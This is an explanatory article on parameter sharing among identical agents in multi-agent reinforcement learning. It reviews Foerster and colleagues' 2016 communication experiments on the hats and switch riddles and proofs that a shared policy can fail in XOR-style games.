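# Parameter sharing among identical agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

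## How identical agents can share one neural network

Parameter sharing is a technique for training several agents at once in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error in a world containing other learners. All the agents act with copies of a single neural network, which is trained on every agent's experience. An alternative is to give each agent its own network. Researchers mostly share parameters among homogeneous agents, such as a fleet of identical warehouse robots. Homogeneous agents have the same possible observations and actions and the same role in the rules, so swapping two of them changes nothing.

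### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation (such as a camera image or its position on a grid), takes an action and gets a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A good policy achieves a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1.

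A Q-value is the return an agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, one of the standard methods that Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018) review in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimates these values from experience. After each step it computes a target, the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value at the next step, and moves the old estimate part of the way there. For example, if the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the highest next Q-value is 5 and γ is 0.9, the target is 5.5 and the error, the target minus the old estimate, is 0.5.

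A deep Q-network replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the square of that error. To keep training stable, an older copy of the network, called the target network, supplies the next-step values, and experience replay stores past steps for training on random batches. Other methods train the policy directly, with an "actor" network that chooses actions and often a "critic" network that estimates how good they are. Agents can share either network or both.

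### Teams that see only part of the world

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the usual model of a cooperative team. All agents choose their actions at the same time, then each receives its own observation and the team receives one joint reward. The environment is partially observable, meaning that no agent sees its full state, so an agent does better if it remembers what it saw earlier. Recurrent networks provide this memory through a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step.

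A central controller for the whole team would have to choose among a number of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 5 actions each, four agents have 625 joint actions and ten agents have almost 10 million. The controller would also need every agent's observations at every step, even after training. The common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents may pool information and weights during training but afterwards each acts only on its own observations. Amato writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined this idea, and he takes it to include any centralised information or coordination during learning. Parameter sharing qualifies on that reading. Because it relies on this coordination, agents that must learn on their own in the field cannot keep sharing one set of weights.

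Agents that learn together face a difficulty that a lone learner does not. Suppose two agents each choose a left or a right door, and the team earns 1 if they choose the same one. While agent B goes left 80% of the time, going left is worth 0.8 to agent A. If B's learning then leads it to go left only 30% of the time, going left is worth 0.3 to A. From A's perspective, the environment has changed, even though the rules of the game are the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem.

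Replay makes the problem worse, because A still learns the old value of 0.8 from its stored steps. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) switched replay off for this reason in *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks*. Their agents already shared weights, so the researchers evidently thought sharing did not remove the problem. This makes sense, because a shared network changes both agents' door preferences together, but each agent's partner still changes its behavior.

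### Three arrangements and one training step of each

Take four homogeneous agents that learn Q-values.

With **separate networks**, agent 1 has weights θ₁, agent 2 has θ₂, and so on. Each agent feeds its observation into its own network and usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but occasionally acts at random to explore. Agent 1 then computes a target from its reward, its next observation and its own target network, and uses the error to update only θ₁, so agent 2's observations don't directly affect θ₁.

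With **one shared network**, all four agents use a single set of weights θ, but each still acts on its own observation. The training algorithm computes a target and an error for each agent from these weights, adds up the four gradients (the directions in which each error would push each weight) and updates θ once. The riddles system of Foerster and colleagues works this way, accumulating gradients over every agent and every step of an episode before it updates. If agent 1's error pushes a weight up by 0.3 and agent 2's pushes it down by 0.1, together they raise it by 0.2. Such opposition between gradients is called gradient conflict.

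**One shared network with an agent index** is trained like one without an index, except that its input also identifies the agent it is acting for. The identifier is usually a one-hot code, so agent 2 of four adds 0, 1, 0, 0 to its observation. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the agents share one Q-network and one replay buffer of 100,000 steps, and the identifier is included so that different roles can emerge despite the shared weights.

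The agent index acts through the first layer. Each index input has its own weights into the hidden units, so switching on agent 2's input shifts each unit by an amount specific to agent 2. All agents share the later layers. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that one policy with an index can, in principle, represent any set of individual policies.

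Sources define parameter sharing differently. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it as equal weights across agents and treats the agent index as an extra. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) includes the index in its description of the technique. Results reported for "parameter sharing" may therefore concern either version, which matters when comparing them.

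Agents that share weights each run their own copy of the network on their own observations and keep their own hidden state. If one agent sees food to its left and another sees food to its right, the same weights can send them in opposite directions. Two agents with the same current view can also act differently if one of them passed a locked door ten steps ago and its hidden state still retains some information about it. A shared network has to give two agents the same Q-values or action probabilities only when their observations, hidden states and any other inputs all match. Even then, agents that sample their actions from the policy can make different moves. Without an agent index, though, the policy cannot reliably send agent 1 left and agent 2 right from identical inputs.

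### What sharing saves

Suppose the network has 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 5 outputs, one per action. Each unit has one weight per incoming connection plus a bias, which is a learned constant. The first hidden layer has 21 × 64 = 1,344 parameters, the second has 65 × 64 = 4,160 and the output layer has 65 × 5 = 325, for a total of 5,829. An index that identifies which of four agents is acting adds four inputs with 64 weights each, or 256 more parameters.

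| Arrangement (four agents) | Parameters to train | Samples per network after 1,000 time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 23,316 | 1,000 |
| One shared network | 5,829 | 4,000 |
| One shared network with an agent index | 6,085 | 4,000 |

The gap widens as the team grows. A hundred agents with separate networks need 582,900 parameters, while a shared network still needs 5,829. Adding a hundred-way index raises that to 12,229, so a shared network with an index grows somewhat with the number of agents.

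The sample column somewhat overstates the benefit of sharing. Four agents in one episode often see much the same events, so 4,000 related samples are less useful for training than 4,000 independent ones. Samples from a teammate with a different job may help little, or may push the policy toward the wrong behavior.

Agents can also learn from everyone's steps while keeping separate networks, an approach Albrecht and colleagues describe as experience sharing. In the example, each network could then learn from 4,000 samples, but the team would still have 23,316 parameters to train. This takes more computation but leaves the agents free to develop different policies.

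### From shared tables to shared networks

The idea of sharing one policy among agents is older than deep learning. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) studied hunters that chased randomly moving prey on a grid and could see only a limited area around themselves. In one experiment, two hunters pursued one prey, and either each learned its own table of Q-values or both updated a shared table. The shared table received twice as many updates at every time step, and the hunters using it converged much faster than the independent pair, but both pairs eventually performed equally well.

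Tan also let hunters average their tables at intervals or replay each other's successful hunts. Both methods sped up learning as well, and the experiments did not show conclusively that any of the three was best. He noted that sharing a policy works only for homogeneous agents, whereas agents that differ can still exchange episodes if they can interpret them. The task was a fair test of learning speed but a poor test of specialisation, because either hunter could catch the prey alone and dividing the work brought no particular reward.

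Researchers revived the idea with deep networks in 2016. The riddles system mentioned above used the same weights for all agents and took each agent's index as input, so that agents could learn quickly and still behave differently. A few months later, *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared teams with and without sharing on tasks where agents had to invent their own signals, and found that success often depended on sharing.

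Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied parameter sharing to larger teams without communication. They compared a central controller, separate policies trained side by side, and one shared policy that takes each agent's index as an input. In each round of their main algorithm, PS-TRPO, all agents act with the current policy. The algorithm pools their experience, estimates how much better each action was than the policy's average, and makes the better actions more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change. On three tasks (trapping evaders on a grid, catching food in a simulated pool, and making walking robots carry a package together), shared and separate policies generally beat the central controller. Gupta and colleagues preferred sharing because it scaled best, and they ran it with 200 pursuers in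 one environment.

Chu and Ye (2017), in *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, started from MADDPG, which gives each agent its own actor and a critic that takes in all agents' observations and actions. They tried a shared actor and critic, a shared actor with separate critics, and a shared actor with a partly shared critic. For N agents, they expected learning to be nearly N times faster, network memory use to fall nearly N-fold, and training data to be more varied.

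The memory saving follows from counting parameters. Chu and Ye reached their speed figure by reasoning, and their test results were mixed. With two agents in the pool task, sharing both the actor and the critic scored about the same as MADDPG, while sharing only the actor did better. Full sharing did poorly on the package task, which Chu and Ye attributed to the walkers' differing rewards.

### Faster learning or blocked specialisation

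This history leads to two conflicting expectations. The first is that sharing parameters speeds learning, because what one agent learns improves all the copies at once and there are fewer weights to train. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with two equal agents that must collect one item together on a 6 × 6 grid. Versions that shared the actor, the critic or both learned in fewer steps than separate networks, and all versions eventually reached a similar policy. This repeats Tan's result from three decades earlier, also on a task where the agents must do the same thing.

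Sharing one network may make it harder for agents to specialise when a task rewards them for behaving differently in the same situation. In an example from the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues, two agents earn a team reward only when each of two landmarks has an agent on it. If the agents must follow identical policies, they cannot learn the best solution. Adding each agent's index to the network's input should in theory let them act differently, but Albrecht and colleagues warn that in practice one network may lack the capacity to represent several distinct strategies.

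*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes parameter sharing as a standard way to reduce the experience that large teams need, but criticizes how often people treat it as a "benign engineering choice". Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, go further and write that fully shared networks "often collapse into homogeneous behaviors". *CocoRNA* (2026), in which agents split the design of an RNA molecule, reports a milder drawback. Separate policies did better than a shared one, but the gap was relatively small. The paper attributes it to each agent adapting to its own sub-task without interference from the others' data.

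Both expectations can be right about the same task. A shared network might improve quickly and then level off below what separate networks reach with enough training, so which performs better would depend on when training stops.

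## Foerster and colleagues' 2016 experiments with and without sharing

In two papers from February and May 2016, Jakob Foerster, Yannis Assael, Nando de Freitas and Shimon Whiteson studied tasks in which agents must invent their own signals. These tasks are a demanding test of parameter sharing because a message brings a team no reward until the receiver interprets it the way the sender uses it, so the agents must learn to send and interpret messages at the same time. Both papers measured the contribution of sharing with an ablation, comparing teams that shared one network with teams whose agents had separate networks.

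### The February system

In February 2016, Foerster and colleagues started from what they called the "naive method", in which each agent trains its own recurrent Q-network and treats its teammates as part of the environment. They made three changes and named the result deep distributed recurrent Q-networks (DDRQN).

- Each agent receives its own previous action as an input. Agents sometimes act at random to explore, so an agent cannot always work out from its observations what it did.
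- All agents use one network, which takes the agent index as an input.
- Training does not use experience replay.

### Ten prisoners in a line

The first test was the hats riddle. Prisoners stand in a line, each wearing a red or a blue hat, and each sees only the hats in front of him. Starting from the back, each says "red" or "blue" and survives if he names the color of his own hat. Everyone hears the answers. In the learning version, the team receives a reward at the end equal to the number of correct answers. Ten prisoners who guess at random get 5 right on average.

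They can do much better if the first speaker uses his answer as a signal. He says "blue" if he sees an odd number of blue hats and "red" otherwise. Each later prisoner adds the blue hats he sees to the "blue" answers he has heard, and says "blue" if the total is odd and "red" if it is even. Suppose the three prisoners in front of the first speaker wear blue, red and blue. He sees two blue hats and says "red". The second prisoner has heard no "blue" and sees one blue hat, so he correctly says "blue". The third has heard one "blue" and sees one blue hat, so he correctly says "red". The fourth has heard one "blue" and sees no hats, so he correctly says "blue". Only the first speaker has to guess, so ten prisoners average 9.5 correct answers.

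Every prisoner in this example, including the first speaker, whose job seems special, follows the same rule. Each counts every "blue" they hear and every blue hat they see, and says "blue" if the total is odd. The hats riddle therefore suits a shared network well, because the team needs a common code but no specialisation.

With ten prisoners, DDRQN came close to the optimal score and did far better than tabular Q-learning, in which each prisoner fills in a separate table. Each table has 512 rows, one for every combination of the nine hats and answers a prisoner can see or hear, and nothing one prisoner learns helps another. When Foerster and colleagues gave each prisoner a separate network, the prisoners scored well below those that shared one. They averaged results over 10 runs and plotted 95% confidence intervals.

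The shared network could also handle lines of different lengths, because its recurrent layers read the answers and hats one at a time. Foerster and colleagues trained it on lines of 3 to 20 prisoners, raising the length whenever performance became nearly optimal. The first speaker's answer then matched the odd-or-even code every time with 3 or 5 prisoners and 79.6% of the time with 8, but only 51% to 53% of the time with 12, 16 or 20. That is about what chance would give, so the network had not learned this code for the longer lines. Prisoners in those lines still scored close to the optimum, and Foerster and colleagues believed that the prisoners were spreading information about the hats over many answers.

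### Three prisoners and a light switch

In the switch riddle, a warden puts prisoners in separate cells and each day takes one of them, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The visitor sees the switch and can change it. He can also announce that every prisoner has visited the room. The team earns 1 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong. If nobody makes the announcement in time, the team gets 0. The time limit for n prisoners is 4n − 6 days, or 6 days for three prisoners and 10 for four.

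The limit means that even a perfect team often earns nothing, because all three prisoners visit within six days in only 540 of the 729 possible sequences, or 74%. An all-knowing team, which Foerster and colleagues call the oracle, would announce as soon as the third prisoner arrived and average 0.74. Under a simple plan called "tell on last day", the team ignores the switch and the last day's visitor makes the announcement. This is right 74% of the time and wrong 26%, so it averages 0.48. That is about 65% of the oracle's average, so communication can add at most the other 35%.

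DDRQN found a strategy that matches the oracle with three prisoners:

- **Day 1.** The visitor turns the switch on.
- **Day 2.** If the same prisoner comes back, he turns the switch off. If a new prisoner comes, he leaves it on. From now on, "on" means that two different prisoners have visited and "off" means that only one has.
- **Day 3 onwards.** A prisoner who has visited before leaves the switch alone. A first-time visitor who finds it off turns it on. A first-time visitor who finds it on knows he is the third and makes the announcement.

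If prisoners 3, 2, 3 and 1 visit on the first four days, prisoner 1 finds the switch on and frees the team on day 4. Each prisoner has to remember whether he has visited and which day it is, so the network needs a memory. As with the hats, though, all of them can follow the same rule. A better-known solution does need specialisation, because one prisoner acts as a counter and only he may turn the switch off, while each of the others turns it on once. That plan is safe when time is unlimited, but it is slow, and the counter rarely gets enough visits in six days.

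The prisoners did not use the switch at first. Foerster and colleagues trained a second team whose switch did nothing, and the two teams performed alike until about 3,500 episodes, when the team with a working switch began to do better.

They then removed DDRQN's three changes one at a time in the three-prisoner version. A team that replayed old steps never reached the optimal score, even after 50,000 episodes. A team whose agents did not receive their last action did little better than "tell on last day". Agents with separate networks did worst and were "essentially unable to learn the task".

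With four prisoners, the switch cannot record the full count, because one, two or three prisoners may have visited and it has only two positions. The agents typically used one position for two visitors and the other for three. The fourth prisoner always made the announcement when he arrived, but about 5% of the time a prisoner made it too early. In most of the 10 runs, the team clearly beat "tell on last day" and ended near 90% of the oracle's score. In some runs it did no better than that plan, even though its agents shared a network.

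### Two ways to learn a message

Centralised training can help agents by letting them share weights and by letting a receiver send corrections to the sender. In the May paper, Foerster and colleagues separated these two effects. They built one method with corrections and one without, and ran each with shared and with separate networks, giving four variants. They also ran a fifth team that shared a network but could not communicate.

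The method without corrections is reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL). Each agent's network produces one set of Q-values for actions and another for messages, and the agent picks the best of each, apart from occasional random choices. With 10 actions and 16 messages, the network needs 26 outputs instead of the 160 needed to score every pair. The other agents receive the message at the next step. The sender learns which messages to send the same way it learns which actions to take, by comparing its estimate with the reward that followed and adjusting its network. No error signal passes between agents. Like DDRQN, RIAL uses each agent's last action as an input and does not use experience replay.

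The method with corrections is differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL, and it works in four steps:

1. The sender's network produces Q-values for its actions and, separately, a real number m as its message.
2. A noisy unit adds random noise to m and squeezes the result through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The receiver gets this number at the next step.
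3. The receiver acts, and training computes the error in its Q-value. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight contributed to an error, traces this error through the receiver's network to the message, and from there into the sender's network.
4. After training, the agents no longer exchange real numbers. The unit sends 1 if m is above 0 and 0 otherwise.

The noise leads the sender to push m far from zero, where rounding the message to a bit changes it little. In most experiments the noise had a standard deviation of 2. If m is 0, noise of +2 or −2 turns the message into 0.88 or 0.12, so the receiver cannot rely on it. If m is 6, the same noise gives almost 1.00 or 0.98, and the receiver sees "yes" either way. Foerster and colleagues found that without noise the messages in the switch riddle stayed bunched around the middle, but with noise they split into two groups.

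### Why a RIAL sender gets no signal at first

RIAL's difficulty is that a sender learns only from the team's reward, and the reward does not depend on the message until the receiver uses it. Foerster and colleagues analyze this problem with a small game in an appendix to the May paper. Agent 1 sees a random digit s₁, either 0 or 1, and sends one bit. Agent 2 sees its own random digit s₂, receives the bit and chooses an action a, which is also 0 or 1 here. The team earns (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a), which is +1 if the sum of the three numbers is even and −1 if it is odd. Agent 2 could earn +1 every time if it knew s₁.

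Suppose s₁ is 0 and agent 2 has not yet learned to use the bit. The team wins when s₂ + a is even and loses when it is odd, and with an untrained agent 2 both outcomes are equally likely. The average reward is therefore 0 after either bit. The sender's Q-value for both bits is also 0, so its expected error is 0. Single episodes produce errors of +1 and −1, but these cancel on average, so the sender does not learn to prefer either bit. RIAL can learn to communicate only if the bits happen to track s₁ for long enough that agent 2 starts to use them.

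DIAL's sender does get a signal, because its update multiplies the error in the receiver's estimate by how that estimate would change if the message changed. Suppose agent 2 saw s₂ = 0, chose a = 0 and estimated a value of 0, and its estimate rises a little when the message rises. If s₁ was 0, the reward is +1, so the estimate was too low and training raises the message for s₁ = 0. If s₁ was 1, the reward is −1, so training lowers the message for s₁ = 1. The two messages move apart, and agent 2 can use the difference to infer s₁. Other digits and actions can move the messages in the opposite direction. These effects would all cancel if the receiver responded to the message identically in every situation, but an untrained network generally doesn't, because its weights are random.

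Foerster's doctoral thesis, *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), repeats the argument but uses it to explain why DIAL copes better with high-dimensional images, whereas the May paper used it to explain why DIAL copes better with random rewards. The May paper's explanation fits the mathematics better, since the small game has random rewards and no images.

This argument holds whether or not the agents share weights. Sharing addresses a different problem, which is getting the agents to agree on what a signal means. In the switch riddle, a visitor cannot tell who last touched the switch, so every prisoner has to give "on" the same meaning. When the prisoners share a network, an update that changes how one of them uses the switch changes it for all of them. With separate networks, four learners have to settle on the same meaning, each from its own visits to the room.

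### Results of the four variants

The May paper used the switch riddle again, with three and four prisoners, and added two games built on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images.

In colour-digit MNIST, each of two agents sees a digit printed in red or green, sends one bit and then chooses between two actions. One part of an agent's reward is +2 or −2 and depends on its action, its own colour and whether its partner's digit is odd or even. The other part is +1 or −1 and depends on its action, its own digit and its partner's colour.

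The agents therefore have to decide what the bit should mean. If it encodes whether the digit is odd or even, the receiver can always win the first part and wins the second part half the time, for an average reward of 2. If it encodes the colour, the receiver can always win the second part but only breaks even on the first, for an average of 1. Even an agent that knew everything about both images could average only 2, because it has to use the same action for both parts. A team can thus settle on the colour code, which works but earns half the maximum average reward.

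In multi-step MNIST, two agents each see a grey digit and must name the other's digit at the fifth step. Each agent sends one bit per step, but the last bit arrives too late to use, leaving four. Three bits can distinguish only 8 digits, so the agents need all four to cover ten. They also have to agree on what each bit means, and they receive the reward, 0.5 for every correct guess, only at the end.

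| Task | Shared DIAL | Separate DIAL | Shared RIAL | Separate RIAL | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, 3 prisoners | Optimal, and fastest | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal | Well below optimal |
| Switch, 4 prisoners | Best, but short of optimal | Similar to shared RIAL | Similar to separate DIAL | No better than no communication | Baseline |
| Colour-digit MNIST | Optimal protocol | Short of optimal | Fluctuated around poor protocols | Fluctuated around poor protocols | Zero |
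| Multi-step MNIST | Optimal protocol | Short of optimal | Failed to learn | Failed to learn | Can only guess |

With three prisoners, all four communicating variants learned the optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, and sharing weights only sped up learning. With four prisoners, RIAL learned to communicate only when the agents shared weights. DIAL with shared weights performed best, while DIAL with separate networks performed about as well as RIAL with a shared one. This suggests that weight sharing and gradients from the receiver can partly substitute for each other.

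In the MNIST games, parameter sharing was necessary for the best result, but it was not enough without a gradient through the message. Foerster and colleagues write that sharing was crucial for reaching the optimal protocol, and DIAL's results support this. But RIAL failed the multi-step game even with a shared network. When Foerster and colleagues sampled 1,000 episodes of that game, they found that the DIAL agents had learned a binary code for the digits.

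Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*, likewise conclude from the 2016 results that learning messages from the team reward alone is not sufficient in most environments. They also compared DIAL's noisy unit with other ways of turning messages into bits. Their own variant sends actual bits from the start of training and uses the noisy unit's gradient only for the backward step, so receivers train on the kind of message they will get later. It was the only method that did not fail in any environment they tested, which means the original unit failed in at least one. DIAL's success in 2016 therefore depended partly on the tasks that Foerster and colleagues chose.

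### Separate networks with three prisoners

The two papers report different results for the simplest case, the switch riddle with three prisoners. Prisoners with separate networks could barely learn it in the February paper but learned it perfectly in the May paper, even with RIAL, which is close to the February method. Both systems fed agents their last actions and used no replay, but they differed in many other ways.

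| | February (DDRQN) | May (RIAL and DIAL) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | One layer of LSTM units | Two layers of GRU units |
| Weight updates | Adam, learning rate 0.001 | RMSProp, learning rate 0.0005 |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 1 |
| Target network | Moves 1% towards the current network at each update | Copies the current network every 100 episodes |
| Visitor's choice | One of On, Off, Tell and None | An action (Tell or None) and a one-bit message |
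| Training routine | Curriculum that raises the number of prisoners | 32 episodes in parallel |

LSTM and GRU units are two kinds of recurrent memory, and Adam and RMSProp are two rules for setting the size of each weight update. The May network also rescaled incoming messages with batch normalisation, which Foerster and colleagues say improved performance and stability.

Neither paper changes these settings one at a time, so their results don't show which one made the separate networks work. The parallel episodes are a plausible explanation. Foerster and colleagues used them to stabilise learning, and separate networks probably need that help more, because each learns from only one prisoner's experience while a shared network learns from all three.

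The amount of training may differ too. The May paper gives 5,000 episodes in its text, but its plots are labeled in epochs. If an epoch is one batch of 32 parallel episodes, 5,000 epochs make 160,000 episodes, more than three times the 50,000 in the February ablations. In that case, the separate networks in the May paper may simply have trained longer.

The February result shows only that three agents needed a shared network to learn this protocol under a particular training recipe. The four-prisoner result from May is stronger evidence for sharing because those experiments used the better recipe, although it too comes from a single recipe. Later benchmark ablations varied the tasks and algorithms much more widely.

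### Changes between the preprint and the published version

The May preprint and the conference version report the same experiments and conclusions, but they differ in a few places that can mislead a reader.

One difficulty is the size of the search problem. Each day, a prisoner is in his cell, in the room with the switch on, or in the room with it off. After t days he can have any of 3ᵗ histories, and in the paper he has four choices for each history. Over T days there are 3 + 9 + … + 3ᵀ = (3ᵀ⁺¹ − 3)/2 histories. With four prisoners and 10 days, each prisoner has 88,572 histories and 4^88,572 possible policies. The team has 4^354,288 joint policies, a number with about 213,000 digits.

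The preprint gives the size of the policy space for four prisoners as 4^88,572, but its own formula for the team yields 4^354,288, the figure Foerster and colleagues print in the proceedings. Both figures are overestimates, because a prisoner in his cell has nothing to decide. The smaller one is the count for a team in which all four prisoners must follow the same policy. Parameter sharing without an agent index imposes this restriction, which cuts the exponent to a quarter. Adding an index makes the larger space available again, at least in principle.

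The plot for four prisoners in the proceedings has a mislabelled curve. The team with separate networks is labelled "DIAL-PS", which looks like an abbreviation of "parameter sharing". The corresponding plot in Foerster's thesis has the label "DIAL-NS". A reader who trusts the label in the proceedings would conclude that sharing made DIAL worse.

The proceedings version also moves the detailed rules of the MNIST games into a supplement, adds a link to the source code, and omits the RMSProp momentum of 0.95 given in the preprint, so anyone repeating the experiments should also check the preprint and the code.

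### Objections and gaps

Five anonymous reviewers assessed Foerster and colleagues' May paper for the 2016 NIPS conference. Their comments were mostly favourable, but several objections affect how much readers can conclude about sharing from the results.

One reviewer objected that the switch experiments covered only three and four agents. Shared DIAL was optimal with three prisoners but fell short of optimal with four, despite roughly ten times as much training, and the reviewer took this as a sign that the method would not scale. The reviewer raised the score slightly after the authors replied, but the switch experiments in the published paper still include at most four agents.

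The benefit of sharing grew between three and four prisoners, as one would expect if separate networks find it harder to agree in larger teams. But two team sizes are too few to establish a trend, and other things changed besides the number of networks. The time limit rose from 6 to 10 days, and with four prisoners a single switch could no longer hold the full count.

Another reviewer wondered whether the paper had found a general concept or had only made one case work through sophisticated engineering, and asked for a simple example that did not need a complex architecture. The disagreement over three prisoners partly supports this objection, since changing the recipe turned near-total failure into success.

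A third reviewer asked whether agents trained with real-valued messages would perform worse when they had to switch to bits. The supplement shows that they can, based on tests of multi-step MNIST with shortened games and different amounts of noise. With noise of 0.5 and only one usable bit, the agents scored about 70% as much with bits as they had in training, because they had learned to pack extra information into the real number. With four usable bits, they lost nothing. With enough noise, there was no loss at any game length.

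The objection that parameter sharing is unnatural is partly a misunderstanding. One reviewer wrote that humans working in teams "do not have shared memories". Agents with shared parameters don't have them either, because each keeps its own hidden state and learns about the others only through messages. They share the parameters that turn experience into behavior. This is no drawback for a company that trains a fleet of robots in a simulator and ships them with the same software. It matters more for the May paper's opening questions about how language emerges, because people don't learn a language with a common brain. Later signalling experiments examine the kinds of codes agents develop when they don't share a network.

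The May paper does not report how many runs its curves average, a serious gap that the reviewers did not raise. It says only "several runs", as does the thesis, and gives no confidence intervals. The only count is three, for the noise tests. The number matters because DDRQN's 10 runs with four prisoners varied so much that some learned to communicate and others barely did. If RIAL varied as much, an average over a few runs could make separate networks appear to always fail when they sometimes succeed, or hide failures among shared networks.

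Both papers compare separate networks with a shared network that receives the agent index, but neither includes a shared network without the index, so the experiments cannot show how much it contributed. It may have contributed little, since identical agents can solve both the hats riddle and the three-prisoner switch riddle with one common rule. For the same reason, these tasks reveal little about whether an index lets agents specialise.

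The experiments also don't show why sharing helped. A shared network learns from every agent's experience, and it also gives every agent the same communication code. The 2016 papers did not test separate networks that each trained on the pooled experience, which would have had the first advantage without the second. If such a team had matched the shared network with four prisoners, the amount of data would be the better explanation, whereas if it had failed, the difficulty of agreeing on a code would be more likely.

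Simulators are now fast enough to run these missing comparisons many times. *JaxMARL* (2023), a library of multi-agent environments that run on graphics processors, includes the switch riddle. With agents acting at random, it simulates about 67 million steps per second across 10,000 simultaneous copies, compared with 27,000 for a single copy of the original program. Training the networks takes additional time, but a six-day episode is so short that dozens of runs per variant should be feasible.

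## Proofs about when a shared policy can be optimal

Agents could solve the hats riddle and the three-prisoner switch riddle without specialising. Later proofs show how much worse a shared policy can perform when agents need to specialise, and how a team can avoid this.

### The XOR game

Two agents each simultaneously choose action A or action B. The team earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the XOR game, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The game lasts one round and the agents observe nothing, so a shared policy that doesn't take an agent index as input is a single number p, the probability of choosing A.

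The agents draw their actions independently. Agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse has the same probability. The expected return is therefore

2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)².

The squared term can only lower the return, and it is zero at p = 1/2, so the best shared policy chooses A and B with equal probability and earns 0.5. At p = 0.9 the team earns 0.18, and at p = 1 it earns 0 because both agents always choose A. Two agents with separate policies can earn 1 if one always chooses A and the other always chooses B.

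A shared Q-network can do worse than choosing actions at random. If each agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, both take the same action and the team earns 0. The team averages 0.5 only if the two Q-values tie exactly and each agent breaks the tie at random.

A coin that both agents can see doesn't help either. Both agents use one value of p after heads and another after tails, and neither value can earn more than 0.5. The agents would need different signals, such as cards marked A and B, one dealt to each. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) covers the related case of agents that know their own place in the team, and points out that they need a common tie-breaking rule or a shared random seed to settle on one of several equally good joint actions. Copies of one network without an index cannot use such a rule, because neither copy knows which half of the joint action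 is its own.

Separate networks can solve the XOR game, but only with a suitable learning method. Let agent 1 choose A with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. The return is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is 1 − 2q. If agent 2 chooses A less than half the time, the slope is positive and agent 1 learns to choose A more often, which pushes agent 2 towards B. Fu and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, can reach an optimal pair. If both agents start at exactly one half, both slopes are zero, so they need random noise in training to push them apart.

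Fu and colleagues also prove that value decomposition, a popular family of Q-learning methods, cannot represent this game's payoffs, with or without sharing. These methods give each agent its own Q-values and require that the agents' individually best actions form the team's best joint action. The XOR game has two best joint actions, (A, B) and (B, A). Individual choices can produce both only if A and B tie for each agent, but then (A, A) and (B, B) would also count as best.

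### Larger teams

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a version of this problem for any even number of agents n. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. With two agents, this is the XOR game.

Suppose that all agents share a policy that chooses 0 with probability θ. Each of the two winning combinations contains n/2 zeros and n/2 ones, so it comes up with probability θ^(n/2) × (1 − θ)^(n/2). The expected return is

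J(θ) = 2 × [θ(1 − θ)]^(n/2).

The product θ(1 − θ) is largest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so the best shared return is 2 × (1/4)^(n/2) = 2/2ⁿ. Separate policies can earn 1, so the best shared policy earns only a fraction 2/2ⁿ of that return, and this fraction halves with each additional agent.

Part of this drop occurs because the game fixes which agents belong to which half, a constraint that many teams of identical agents don't face. With four agents, the choices 0, 0, 1, 1 earn 1. If agents 1 and 3 trade actions, the team plays 1, 0, 0, 1 and earns 0. Because swapping two agents can change the result, agents in teams of four or more are not fully homogeneous.

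If any even split earned 1, the agents would be homogeneous, and tossing fair coins would succeed with probability C(n, n/2)/2ⁿ, where C(n, n/2) counts the ways to choose half the team. That probability falls much more slowly as n grows. But the probability of success can also fall steeply for fully homogeneous agents. Fu and colleagues define a permutation game in which n agents each choose one of n actions and earn 1 only if all their choices differ. The best shared policy picks uniformly at random and succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ.

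| Agents | Kuba and colleagues' game | Any even split wins | Permutation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.273 | 0.0024 |

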